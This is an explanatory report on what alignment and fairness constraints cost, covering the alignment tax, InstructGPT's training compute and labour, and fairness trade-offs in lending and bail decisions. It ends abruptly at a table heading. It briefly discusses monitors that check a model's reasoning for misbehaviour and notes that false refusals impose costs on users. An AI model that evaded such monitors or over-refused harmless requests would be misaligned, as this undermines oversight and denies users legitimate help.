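# What ethical constraints on AI systems cost in computing, human review and compliance

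## What a value constraint is and how its cost is counted

A value constraint is a requirement that people place on an AI system for ethical reasons, such as fairness, safety or accountability. Developers can build it into training, add it when the system runs, or impose it through staff and rules. Training takes computing and labour, a safety filter uses computing on each request, reviewers need salaries, and the constraint may make the system worse at some tasks. AI safety researchers call these extra costs an alignment tax or safety tax. Their size matters because companies and regulators choose safeguards partly by guessing what they cost, and the guesses range from nothing to a ruinous amount.

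Lending is one of the oldest examples. US law has forbidden discrimination in credit since 1974, and lenders have used scoring algorithms for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders comply. Participants at regulated lenders described a dedicated fair lending unit that sorts models by risk, checks input variables for proxies for race or other protected characteristics, and tests the riskiest models for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than others. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, removed liability for disparate impact from its credit regulation, although courts have consistently read the underlying statute to prohibit disparate impact.

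A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is under another kind of value constraint, which its developer usually trains into the model and may back up with a separate filter. A constraint can also be entirely outside the model, as when a welfare office's software recommends stopping a benefit but a caseworker has to sign before the payment stops. This requires staff time and adds waiting, but doesn't change the software's accuracy score.

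### Where the phrase came from

Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what the people responsible for it intend. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that an aligned advanced AI would take longer to build than an unaligned one, because it needs extra code and testing and its developers can't do everything the fastest way. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what he wants and making it competent, and called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

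He posted the slides that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment there that the tax applied only to alignment, not to the separate job of making a system competent. That original sense doesn't cover a fairness rule in lending or a caseworker's signature, but their costs can be counted the same way.

Christiano thought people could either find the will to pay the tax or reduce it. The EA Forum entry on the term lists persuading individual actors and helping groups coordinate as ways to get people to pay. Reducing the tax means advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or making existing algorithms easier to align.

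The LessWrong entry describes two limiting cases. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, aligning the system removes all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. According to the entry, the actual tax probably falls somewhere between. A tax well below the maximum can still be prohibitive, because an alternative with a lower tax is enough for a developer to abandon the aligned system.

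### Three kinds of cost and one unit

The "tax" can take several forms besides money. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) compared AI systems by how well they perform, how much they cost to build and operate, and how soon they can exist. He separated the three because different contests reward different ones. If the first project to pass some threshold takes everything, a system that is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late.

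In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, similarly divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is the ability a system loses on a task compared with an unconstrained system, or "unaligned baseline". Development taxes are the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. Plainer names for the three are performance cost, development cost and delay cost. Leike counts delay in days, so converting it to money requires estimating what each day of earlier release would have earned.

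Researchers still use the term "safety tax" loosely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on adding synthetic data about AI behaviour to a model's early training, measures the tax by implementation complexity and lost capability, but not by delay. Two published figures for the safety tax may therefore measure different things.

Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. Researchers had mostly reported the loss as points on standard tests, but it is hard to say what three points on a reading test are worth. Suppose an aligned model scores below the baseline on some capability. If it needs T% more inference computing (the computing that a trained model uses to produce answers) to match the baseline's score, the tax on that capability is T%.

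A hypothetical service answers one million requests a day and spends $0.01 on computing for each, or $10,000 a day. These figures are illustrative.

In Leike's simplest example, the aligned model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one. That doubles the computing, so the tax is 100%, and the service's daily bill goes from $10,000 to $20,000. His other example has the model produce four answers, but only on 10% of tasks. He multiplies four by 10% and gets 40%. This is a slip, or at least a change of method, because it counts the one answer that the unaligned model would have produced anyway. Counting only the extra answers, as the doubling example does, gives three times 10%, or 30%. The service's bill confirms it:

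- 900,000 requests with one answer each cost $9,000.
- 100,000 requests with four answers each cost $4,000.
- The total is $13,000, which is 30% above $10,000.

A system that produces *n* answers on a share *q* of its requests has a tax of *q* × (*n* − 1). Using Leike's figure of 40% would overstate the service's extra cost by $1,000 a day.

The conversion assumes that more attempts recover the lost performance. This is plausible for a coding problem, where a test can identify a working answer, but not for a request the model declines every time, where no amount of sampling helps. Choosing the best answer also takes computing, which the formula leaves out. The result applies to only one capability at a time, so it can be 30% for translation and zero for arithmetic.

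Developers still use the idea. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes replacing a larger model with a smaller one that does more reasoning. The smaller model can be about as capable, and its written reasoning is easier to check for misbehaviour, but it needs more computing at inference, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

### Why a constraint cannot raise the best score

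There is a simple argument that every constraint costs something or at best nothing. Let *M* be all the systems that a developer could build, and let *f* be the score that the developer wants to maximise. A constraint rules out some of the systems and leaves a smaller set *K*. Every system in *K* was already in *M*, so the best score in *K* cannot be higher than the best score in *M*:

max *f* over *K* ≤ max *f* over *M*

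Economists long said the same about pollution rules. They reasoned that a rule narrows a firm's options and so lowers its profit, since a firm that could profit by polluting less would already be doing so (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011, *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*). Around 1991, Michael Porter of Harvard Business School challenged that view, claiming that well-designed regulation could make firms more competitive. Twenty years later, Ambec and colleagues still found the evidence conflicting.

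The inequality holds for the best achievable score on an unchanged objective. Measurements compare two actual systems on an available test, where the constrained system can score as well as the unconstrained one or even better.

One reason is that the constraint may not bind. Take another invented example, a lender with three candidate models. Model A is 82% accurate and approves two groups at rates 12 percentage points apart. Model B is also 82% accurate, with a gap of 5 points, and Model C is 80% accurate, with a gap of 2. A rule that caps the gap at 6 points doesn't reduce accuracy, because B is allowed. If the cap drops to 3 points, only C is allowed, and accuracy falls by 2 points. Equally accurate alternatives like B are apparently common. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) discusses research on model multiplicity, the finding that developers can often build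 many models with the same accuracy that treat individuals and groups quite differently. Developers still have to search for a model like B, so a rule that doesn't reduce accuracy can still add development costs.

The baseline may also have been worse than it needed to be. If the lender had been using a fourth model with 79% accuracy and found B only because the rule forced a search, the measured cost would be minus 3 points. The inequality would still hold, because the lender could have found B without any rule. Something similar happened with early chatbots. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) reports how language models did on two Python coding tests, with and without a prompt that set up a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Small models did significantly worse with the prompt, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did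 noticeably better. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the larger models must already have had an ability that testing without the prompt failed to bring out.

The score itself may also leave out what people care about or measure it wrongly. Leike noted that raw language models are hard to use because they are not trained to help, and that standard tests do not measure this. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to raw models of similar size, even though training its first version had lowered some test scores.

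Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved a sharper version for fairness rules. They suppose that the training data misrepresent a disadvantaged group, for instance because many of its good borrowers are missing from the records. In one of their examples, half of the group look creditworthy, and the best possible rule approves exactly those people, with an error rate of one third because repayment is partly luck. If two thirds of the group's actual repayers are missing from the data, recorded defaulters outnumber recorded repayers by three to two among the people who look creditworthy, and a learning algorithm that minimises error on these data rejects the whole group.

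| Rule for the disadvantaged group | Error on the biased data | Error on the true population |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 25% | 50% |
| Approve those who look creditworthy | 33% | 33% |

Blum and Stangl propose a fairness constraint called equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. Under their assumptions, the constraint makes the algorithm recover the best rule. A lender who measured accuracy only on the biased data would report that the constraint had lowered it by 8 percentage points for this group, when it had actually raised it by 17. The assumptions are strong, because the two groups must truly repay at the same rate, the other group must be large enough, and the proof requires unlimited data. If repayment rates really differ, the result does not apply, and fairness may again reduce accuracy.

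### The choice of baseline

A constraint's cost is the difference between two systems, so it can depend on which two are compared. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports three recurring thresholds that lenders use to decide whether a fairer model performs well enough to replace the current one. Some lenders accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the current model's performance. Others accept it if it falls inside the current model's confidence interval, the range that could be due to chance. A third group requires only that it beat an earlier version of their own system. Suppose the current model is 80% accurate, its predecessor was 76%, and the fairer candidate reaches 77.5%. The candidate fails the two-point test because it is 2.5 points less accurate than the current model, but it passes the third test because it is 1.5 points more accurate than the predecessor.

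The spread is wider for chatbots. One baseline is the raw pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Compared with that baseline, alignment seems to add more usefulness than it takes away. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, argues that GPT-4 is far more useful than its raw version. It adds that the leading laboratories all adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training, because it made their models better products.

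A commenter on the essay objected to the comparison because ratings reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, and a developer could ask raters to reward helpfulness alone. The commenter expected that to improve the model's abilities, though neither side ran the experiment. For most purposes, a model trained only to be helpful is the right baseline for measuring how refusals affect a model's abilities. A comparison with the raw model would also count the effects of instruction training as effects of the value constraint.

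Outside researchers seldom have a helpful-only version of a commercial model, so some approximate one by removing the refusals from a released model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a safety-training method mainly on such stripped models, which had to learn safety from scratch, and then repeated the work on the original releases of three models. On the releases, a standard training method already left harmful answers at or near zero in five of nine combinations of model and test, so more safety training could improve those results very little. A study that started from the releases would also leave out the cost of the safety training the original developers had already done. However, removing refusals may damage a model's other abilities and make the baseline look weaker than a true helpful-only model.

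Published experiments do not always match the definition of "alignment tax" they use. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on general tests minus the safety-trained model's score. But its experiments start with the "Instruct" versions of two models, which had already learned to follow instructions, so they measure the loss from further safety training on a partly aligned model. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) uses "alignment tax" only for the loss of pretrained abilities during a model's first round of alignment, and attributes losses in later rounds mainly to conflict between aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

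Even with a sensible baseline, some of the measured loss may have little to do with the value. Sun and colleagues list badly chosen data, poorly calibrated refusals, optimiser settings and sensitive tests among the possible causes. A better training recipe could remove such losses without loosening the constraint. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language model evaluation, concludes that researchers should measure safety, fit with users' preferences and usefulness together, and not assume that a loss is unavoidable.

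Yudkowsky originally compared two ways of developing a very powerful AI, one careful and one not, and nobody can yet run that experiment. Another commenter on the 2024 essay observed that alignment work might on average make AI more useful while a safe version of such a powerful system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. Test scores from today's chatbots are relevant to whether alignment work makes AI more useful, but they provide little evidence about how much harder the safe version would be to build.

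### How often the cost falls, and on whom

Some costs arise once, while others recur each time the system is used. Safety training is a one-time development cost, and Leike judged that most of it does not depend on the size of the model. A monitor is a classifier or model that checks another model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity, and it runs for as long as the service does. Its cost is measured as overhead, which is the extra computing as a percentage of what the task would need without the constraint.

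On the invented service, a monitor with a 10% overhead costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A one-time training project at $365,000 would cost the same in the first year and nothing in the second, unless the developer replaced the model. With a hundredth of the traffic, the monitor would cost $3,650 a year. The training project would still cost $365,000, or $0.10 per request over one year, which is ten times the cost of the computing that the request itself uses. A fixed cost is therefore higher per request for a small company than for a large one with more traffic.

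Percentages also need care, because a large percentage increase in one cost can be a small share of the total budget. Leike imagines AI systems doing the alignment research for each new model, at a computing cost of 1% of that model's development budget. A 1,000% tax on the research would raise its cost to only 11% of the budget.

Human review, in which a person examines an AI decision before or after it takes effect, is also a recurring cost. Its size depends largely on the escalation rate, the share of cases that a system passes on to a more expensive check or to a person. If the service sent one request in a thousand to a reviewer, at an invented price of $1 per review, it would pay $1,000 a day, as much as it pays for the monitor that reads everything.

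The developer's accounts do not show all of these costs. When a system declines or blocks a harmless request (a false refusal), the user bears the loss, and the developer may even save a little computing because refusals are usually short. Many of the benefits also go to people outside the company. A lender pays its fair lending staff, but much of the gain goes to applicants whom a cruder model would have turned down. The people protected by a chatbot's refusal to help with weapons may never have used the chatbot. A safeguard can therefore be worth far more than it costs and still be a loss to the company that pays for it. Economists did not expect firms to adopt pollution controls voluntarily for the same reason.

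## Fairness constraints in systems that score people

Lenders, courts and public agencies use models to score people on the chance of some future event, such as repaying a loan or committing a crime. They turn scores into decisions by setting a threshold, such as the score above which an applicant gets a loan or a defendant stays in jail. Most fairness constraints on these systems apply to the decisions and require some rate to be equal across groups. Meeting that requirement can reduce profit, accuracy or public safety.

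### From a score to a decision rule

Researchers have proposed several rates to equalise. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, so a lender would approve the same share of applicants in each group. Predictive equality requires equal false-positive rates, so among bail defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, a court would detain the same share of each group. Equal opportunity, the condition in Blum and Stangl's lending result, equalises approval rates only among people who would repay.

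Any of these can be written as a constraint on an optimisation problem. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender *g*, a default loses *l*, and *p* is an applicant's chance of repaying. The expected profit from a loan is *g* × *p* − *l* × (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above *l* / (*g* + *l*). Without a constraint, the lender does best by approving everyone above that single threshold. Let *d* be 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a refused one. With statistical parity, the problem becomes:

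maximise the sum of *d* × [*g* × *p* − *l* × (1 − *p*)] over all applicants, subject to equal approval rates in both groups

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved for bail decisions that the best rule under statistical parity or predictive equality still uses thresholds, but a different one for each group. Under statistical parity, a lender, for example, must approve the same share of each group. It should approve the people in each group who are most likely to repay, so when the groups' scores differ, approving equal shares requires different thresholds.

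The loss has a standard measure. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, studied how to divide resources among several parties and defined the price of fairness as the relative loss of efficiency under a fair division. The same ratio works for a lender's profit:

price of fairness = (best value without the constraint − best value with it) / best value without the constraint

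### A lending example

A hypothetical lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default, so it breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. It has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and its scores are correct.

| Chance of repaying | Expected profit per loan | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | $80 | 400 | 200 |
| 88% | $40 | 200 | 200 |
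| 76% | −$20 | 200 | 300 |
| 60% | −$100 | 200 | 300 |

With a single threshold at 80%, the lender approves 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, and expects a profit of $64,000. It could equalise the approval rates by turning away 200 people in group A who are worth $40 each, which would cost $8,000, or by approving another 200 people in group B at an expected loss of $20 each, which would cost $4,000. The second option is cheaper and reduces the expected profit to $60,000, so the price of fairness is 6.25%.

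At that cost of $4,000, the lender approves loans for 200 more people in group B. About 152 of them will repay and 48 will default, and defaulting hurts the borrower as well as the lender. Nobody in group A loses a loan, but 200 applicants in group A are refused with a score of 76%, while most people in group B with that score are approved.

The cost of equal approval changes if the lender has a fixed budget. With money for exactly 1,000 loans, the lender has to give 500 to each group. That means replacing 100 people from group A at 88% with 100 from group B at 76%. Each swap costs $60, for a total loss of $6,000, or 9.4%. With money for only 400 loans, equal approval costs nothing, because both groups have 200 applicants at 96%.

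### Pretrial detention in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what a court would lose by applying fairness constraints when it decides which defendants to hold before trial. They used records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had compiled. Each defendant had a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. The researchers trained their own model to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years without using race. Their model was slightly more accurate than COMPAS.

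They then looked for the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rates as medium or high risk. They did this with no fairness condition and under each of three conditions, averaging the results over 100 random splits of the data. The third condition, conditional statistical parity, requires equal detention rates only among defendants with a similar number of prior convictions.

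| Condition | Detainees whom the safety-only rule would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

The court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants under every rule, so each fairness constraint changes only who is detained. Under statistical parity, the court detains 51 people whom the safety-only rule would have released, and releases 51 riskier people instead.

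The safety-only rule detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The fairness conditions narrow these gaps but lead to the extra crime shown in the table. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest ways to ease this tradeoff, such as collecting better data, detaining fewer people overall, or sending risky defendants to community supervision instead of jail.

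### Public services with short lists

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) expected to find a similar trade-off between fairness and accuracy in programmes that give out help. Three of their cases came from work with government agencies, and the fourth was a hypothetical programme built on public data from DonorsChoose, a charity where teachers raise money for their classrooms.

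| Setting | What the model looks for | Places on the list | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | People likely to be jailed within a year, for mental health outreach | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| San José, California | Rental housing likely to have a serious safety violation | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| El Salvador | Students likely to drop out | 10,000 | Over-age students and others |
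| DonorsChoose | Projects likely to miss their funding goal | 1,000 | School poverty |

They measured accuracy as precision, the share of the list that really had the predicted problem. Their fairness condition was equal recall, meaning that the list reaches the same share of the people in need in each group. This is equal opportunity applied to a programme that offers help. They set a separate threshold for each group on one set of past records and tested the thresholds on later records, as an agency would have to do.

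Without the adjustment, recall in Johnson County was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the gap in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The adjustment greatly reduced these gaps and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting, which is five people on a list of 500 or 100 students on El Salvador's list of 10,000. The differences in precision were not statistically significant, but their small size is better evidence that little precision was lost, because the tests covered only five to ten time periods and could have missed a small loss.

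The method also took little work to develop. A more elaborate version, which chose the best model for each group separately, did no better on precision and was worse at closing the gap for Hispanic residents of Johnson County, who were only about 11% of the people scored.

### Why both results can be right

The two studies disagree partly because one reports a relative rise in crime and the other reports a change in precision in percentage points. In an invented example, a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of the 700 it releases commit a violent crime. A 9% rise means about six more violent crimes, so the 300 detainees include about six fewer people who would have committed one, and precision falls by about two percentage points. The 4% rise for conditional statistical parity lowers precision by just under one point, which Rodolfa and colleagues would have called negligible. But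 six violent crimes matter more than six wasted offers of help, so a similar loss of precision can be acceptable in one programme and not in the other.

Statistical parity requires a court to detain the same share of each group, even if one group has a larger share of high-risk defendants. Under equal recall, a program selects the same share of the people in need from each group, so a group where need is more common can receive more places.

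Capacity is fixed in both studies, but the lists are much shorter in the second. El Salvador's covers about 3% of the students in a year, while the Florida rule detains 30% of defendants. Rodolfa and colleagues think short lists help because many people just above and below the cut-off have real needs, so swapping some of them reduces precision only slightly. The invented lender with money for only 400 loans is an extreme case. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because when they varied the length of the Johnson County list, precision hardly changed at any length they tried. They also expect a larger loss of precision where a model predicts much less well for one group than for another.

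Newer measurements vary just as widely. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adjusted the decisions of trained models and could compute the loss of accuracy on five datasets. The loss was at most 3.5 percentage points on COMPAS and US census data, and one constrained COMPAS model was slightly more accurate than its baseline. On the FairGround dataset, three types of model each closed about 96% of the gap in selection rates, but they lost 15.9, 14.8 and 1.0 points of accuracy respectively. Some of the loss comes from a change in what the decision rule optimises, so fairness may not account for all of it. Still, the choice of model matters a lot, and a developer who tried only the first type would have concluded that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy.

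The loss of accuracy also depends on how strictly the developer enforces the fairness condition. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) added a penalty for unfairness during training and varied its strength on four standard datasets. Accuracy stayed fairly stable under mild and moderate penalties and dropped visibly under strong ones. A single figure for lost accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much unfairness remains.

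### When the records are wrong

All of these figures measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, which may be biased. The Florida data record arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, a black defendant may be more likely to be arrested than a white defendant who did the same thing, and the model will underestimate the risk from white defendants. Part of the measured loss of safety would then be an error in the data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is less of a problem for violent crime, since the racial make-up of people arrested for violence is close to what victims report. The objection is stronger for minor offences. It also applies to the Johnson County study, which uses jail bookings as its outcome, because equal recall for bookings doesn't guarantee equal recall for people who need mental health care.

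Lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, so a fairness constraint can raise profit even when the lender measures a loss, as in Blum and Stangl's example. Suppose the people in group B whom the invented lender scores at 76% actually repay 84% of the time. Each of the 200 extra loans then earns $20 instead of losing $20, so equal approval raises profit from $64,000 to $68,000, while the lender forecasts a fall to $60,000. Because the break-even point is 80%, underestimating repayment by just over four points is enough to make a gain look like a loss.

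A bias in the other direction would make the constraint cost more than it appears to, so doubts about the data are not enough reason to assume that fairness is free. The remedy is better data, which also costs money. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, points to earlier projects that improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or correcting for known bias.

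### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Setting a separate threshold for each group is the cheapest way to meet many fairness conditions, but US lenders generally can't do this because fair lending law forbids disparate treatment, which includes basing decisions on race or sex. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect courts to face a similar obstacle with bail, where race-specific thresholds would trigger the strictest standard of constitutional review.

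The legal ban on using race and gender in lending models is a fairness constraint with a cost. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men were less profitable than loans to women. The company's risk estimates were inaccurate for some groups. Adding race and gender to the model would correct them but break the law.

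A lender can look for another model that performs about as well, does not use group membership to score people, and produces a smaller gap. Most of the lenders' staff and advisers whom Black and colleagues interviewed described a simple method of removing one input at a time, retraining the model and checking whether the gap shrinks. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed almost as well as the original.

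Critics of the legal duty to search for less discriminatory models have complained that the search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide when to stop. Let *c* be the cost of training one more model and *b* the value of reducing the gap by one point. The lender should continue as long as *b* times the expected reduction from the next model exceeds *c*. Nobody knows that expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. A lender can show this limit to a court as evidence that further searching would achieve little.

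Researchers tested the method on public data about income, employment and mortgages, retraining models with random variations. The gap between groups often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than five. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a point. The researchers estimated that training all of the roughly four million models would cost about $165 on rented servers, or $0.00004 each.

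Those models were trained on samples of only 3,000 records, while real lenders may use millions of records with thousands of inputs. But even if a lender's model cost $40 to train, a million times as much, training 60 of them would cost $2,400. If the lender valued each one-point reduction in the gap at $10,000, it should keep training models until it expected the next one to reduce the gap by less than 0.004 points, which could mean training well over 60.

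A larger dataset would probably also make the models more alike, so retraining would be less likely to find a fairer one. Retraining doesn't always produce a fair enough model. In Johnson County, all the unadjusted models that Rodolfa and colleagues tried had large racial gaps, and only the separate thresholds closed them.

Staff time is likely to cost more than computing. Many lenders keep the people who build models apart from the people who test them for bias, so that the builders never see data on race. One engineer in Black and colleagues' study said the builders may learn only that they have to change the model, without seeing the analysis they would need to work out how. The two teams then pass versions back and forth. Another participant said the arrangement requires two complete modelling teams. One lender gives its builders an automatic tool that estimates bias, but limits how often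 they can run it, because enough runs would let them infer the demographic data.

There are also long arguments about how much performance a lender should give up. Some modellers refuse any alternative that scores even slightly below the original. Participants found this inconsistent, because the same firms wait to retrain a model until changing conditions have reduced its performance by 2.5% or even 5%. Business executives make the final decision, and they can reject a fairer model as too expensive if they accept the legal risk.

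One participant at a lender said that without that risk "we wouldn't even do this review," but the risk is now smaller for some products. The federal rule that removed disparate impact from the credit regulation took effect in July 2026. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the rule leaves state laws and the Fair Housing Act in place, so mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims. Two organisations sued over the change in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Unless they win, a lender has less legal reason to search for a fairer model for credit cards or car loans than for mortgages, even though the search costs about the same.

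## What alignment training costs in compute, labour and capability

A lender can retrain a small scoring model for a fraction of a cent, so it can build thousands and pick the fairest. Developers can't search for a well-behaved large language model that way because pretraining even one is very expensive. They usually pretrain a single model and then change how it behaves with shorter stages of training. These stages require computing and paid human judgement, delay release, and can make the model worse at things it could already do.

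### The steps and what each one uses

InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3, is an early example of alignment training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and collected prompts, mostly from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. The contractors wrote the first prompts themselves because customers rarely wrote instructions for the original GPT-3.

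Contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are examples of the answers a good assistant would give. OpenAI then trained the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning that used about 13,000 prompts.

A contractor then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K* × (*K* − 1) / 2 pairs, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. The training data contained rankings for about 33,000 prompts. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, although any two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

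These comparisons train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. If one answer scores *r* and another scores *s*, the model's predicted chance that a contractor prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r* − *s*)), so a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted chance of the choices the contractors actually made. OpenAI kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters even for the largest InstructGPT, which had 175 billion, because the smaller size saved computing and larger reward models could be unstable in training.

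In reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the PPO algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its supervised version. InstructGPT generated 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts at this step, and none needed a human label.

Evaluation also requires human labour. Contractors rated answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, then repeated the evaluation.

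The labour bill for a project of this size can be modest. Contractors handled at most about 65,000 prompts for the demonstrations and rankings, including the data that OpenAI set aside for checking. If each prompt took ten minutes and contractors earned $20 an hour (both figures are invented), the work would take about 11,000 hours, or 270 for each of the 40 contractors. Their wages would total about $218,000, excluding recruitment and supervision.

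### Computing, total cost and time

OpenAI reported the computing for the 175-billion-parameter models in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.65% |

An outside estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) agrees with OpenAI's for supervised fine-tuning, at about 0.1% of pretraining compute, but is lower for the reward model and reinforcement learning, at about 0.2% combined.

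The difference probably arises because OpenAI also kept training the model on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning, so that it would not lose other skills. OpenAI used eight pieces of this text for every answer the model wrote, or about two million in all. If each piece filled the model's window of 2,048 tokens (short chunks of text), the total was 4.2 billion tokens. GPT-3's pretraining used 300 billion, so the extra text needed about 1.4% as much computing. Adding the outside estimate of 0.2% gives 1.6%, very close to OpenAI's figure. On this reckoning, most of the computing for reinforcement learning went on preserving old skills rather than teaching the new behaviour.

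Computing is also a small part of the total. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike made a "pretty rough" guess that InstructGPT's whole development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's, including writing the code, hiring and managing the contractors, computing and the researchers' own work. The percentages in the table cannot simply be subtracted from his, because they are shares of computing and cover only the final training runs. But the gap suggests that researchers and software cost more than the final runs did.

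Alignment training first took OpenAI about nine months. Each step depends on the one before, and most need several attempts and some debugging. Leike wrote that OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three months, because it could reuse much of the data and code. He didn't expect this saving to last, because contractors' rankings become unreliable once models do work that people struggle to judge, and developers then have to build new ways of checking answers with AI assistance.

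These figures describe models from the early 2020s, and a more recent recipe uses far more examples. For *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of 2.15 million conversations assembled by the developers of the open OLMo 3 models. That is over 150 times the number of demonstrations used for InstructGPT. Two passes through the mixture came to about 4 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the base training. Only 150,000 of the conversations, or 7%, were about safety. If they were of average length, the safety part of fine-tuning added about 0.05% to the tokens used in base training.

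For small models, alignment training also takes very little computing in absolute terms. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, reports that on a single machine with eight A100 processors, supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 instructions took less than an hour and PPO reached its best results in less than two. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer method that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, took less than three hours on half the processors.

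AlpacaFarm also tested a method with no training cost, in which the model writes 16 answers to each request and the reward model picks the best. In Leike's unit this is a tax of 1,500%, since the service pays for 15 extra answers per request. The computing bill for the hypothetical service in the first section would rise from $10,000 to $160,000 a day, so even a fairly expensive training run would soon be cheaper.

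### Replacing human labels with AI feedback

People would need about 360,000 hours to write 2.15 million conversations at ten minutes each. Developers can avoid much of this kind of labour by having AI models write or judge the examples. To have a language model judge, a developer shows it a prompt, two answers and some written criteria, and asks which answer is better. The model's choice replaces a contractor's in the reward model's training data. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the criteria are a written list of principles.

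People still have to write the principles and check some of the judgements, but each extra judgement costs much less. At a hypothetical price of $0.01 per AI judgement, 65,000 judgements would cost $650, compared with $218,000 for the contractors.

Published training costs can leave out the expense of preparing response data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports its training time without this preparation, which it treats as a separate expense. Its own method spends nothing on answers from an outside model, but that zero excludes the computing used to generate the model's own answers and the work of collecting or translating the questions. A developer can also replace a paid service with a free model on its own machines, but this still uses computing and can change the quality of the examples.

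Cheap judgements can contain consistent errors, which a reward model will learn. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that using language models to evaluate other models makes the results less certain unless someone checks them against human judgement or real tasks. Training costs therefore still include some human review.

### Lost skills and how OpenAI repaired them

The first version of InstructGPT was worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. The table gives scores for the largest models when the prompt contained no worked examples. The last column is for the version that also trained on pretraining text.

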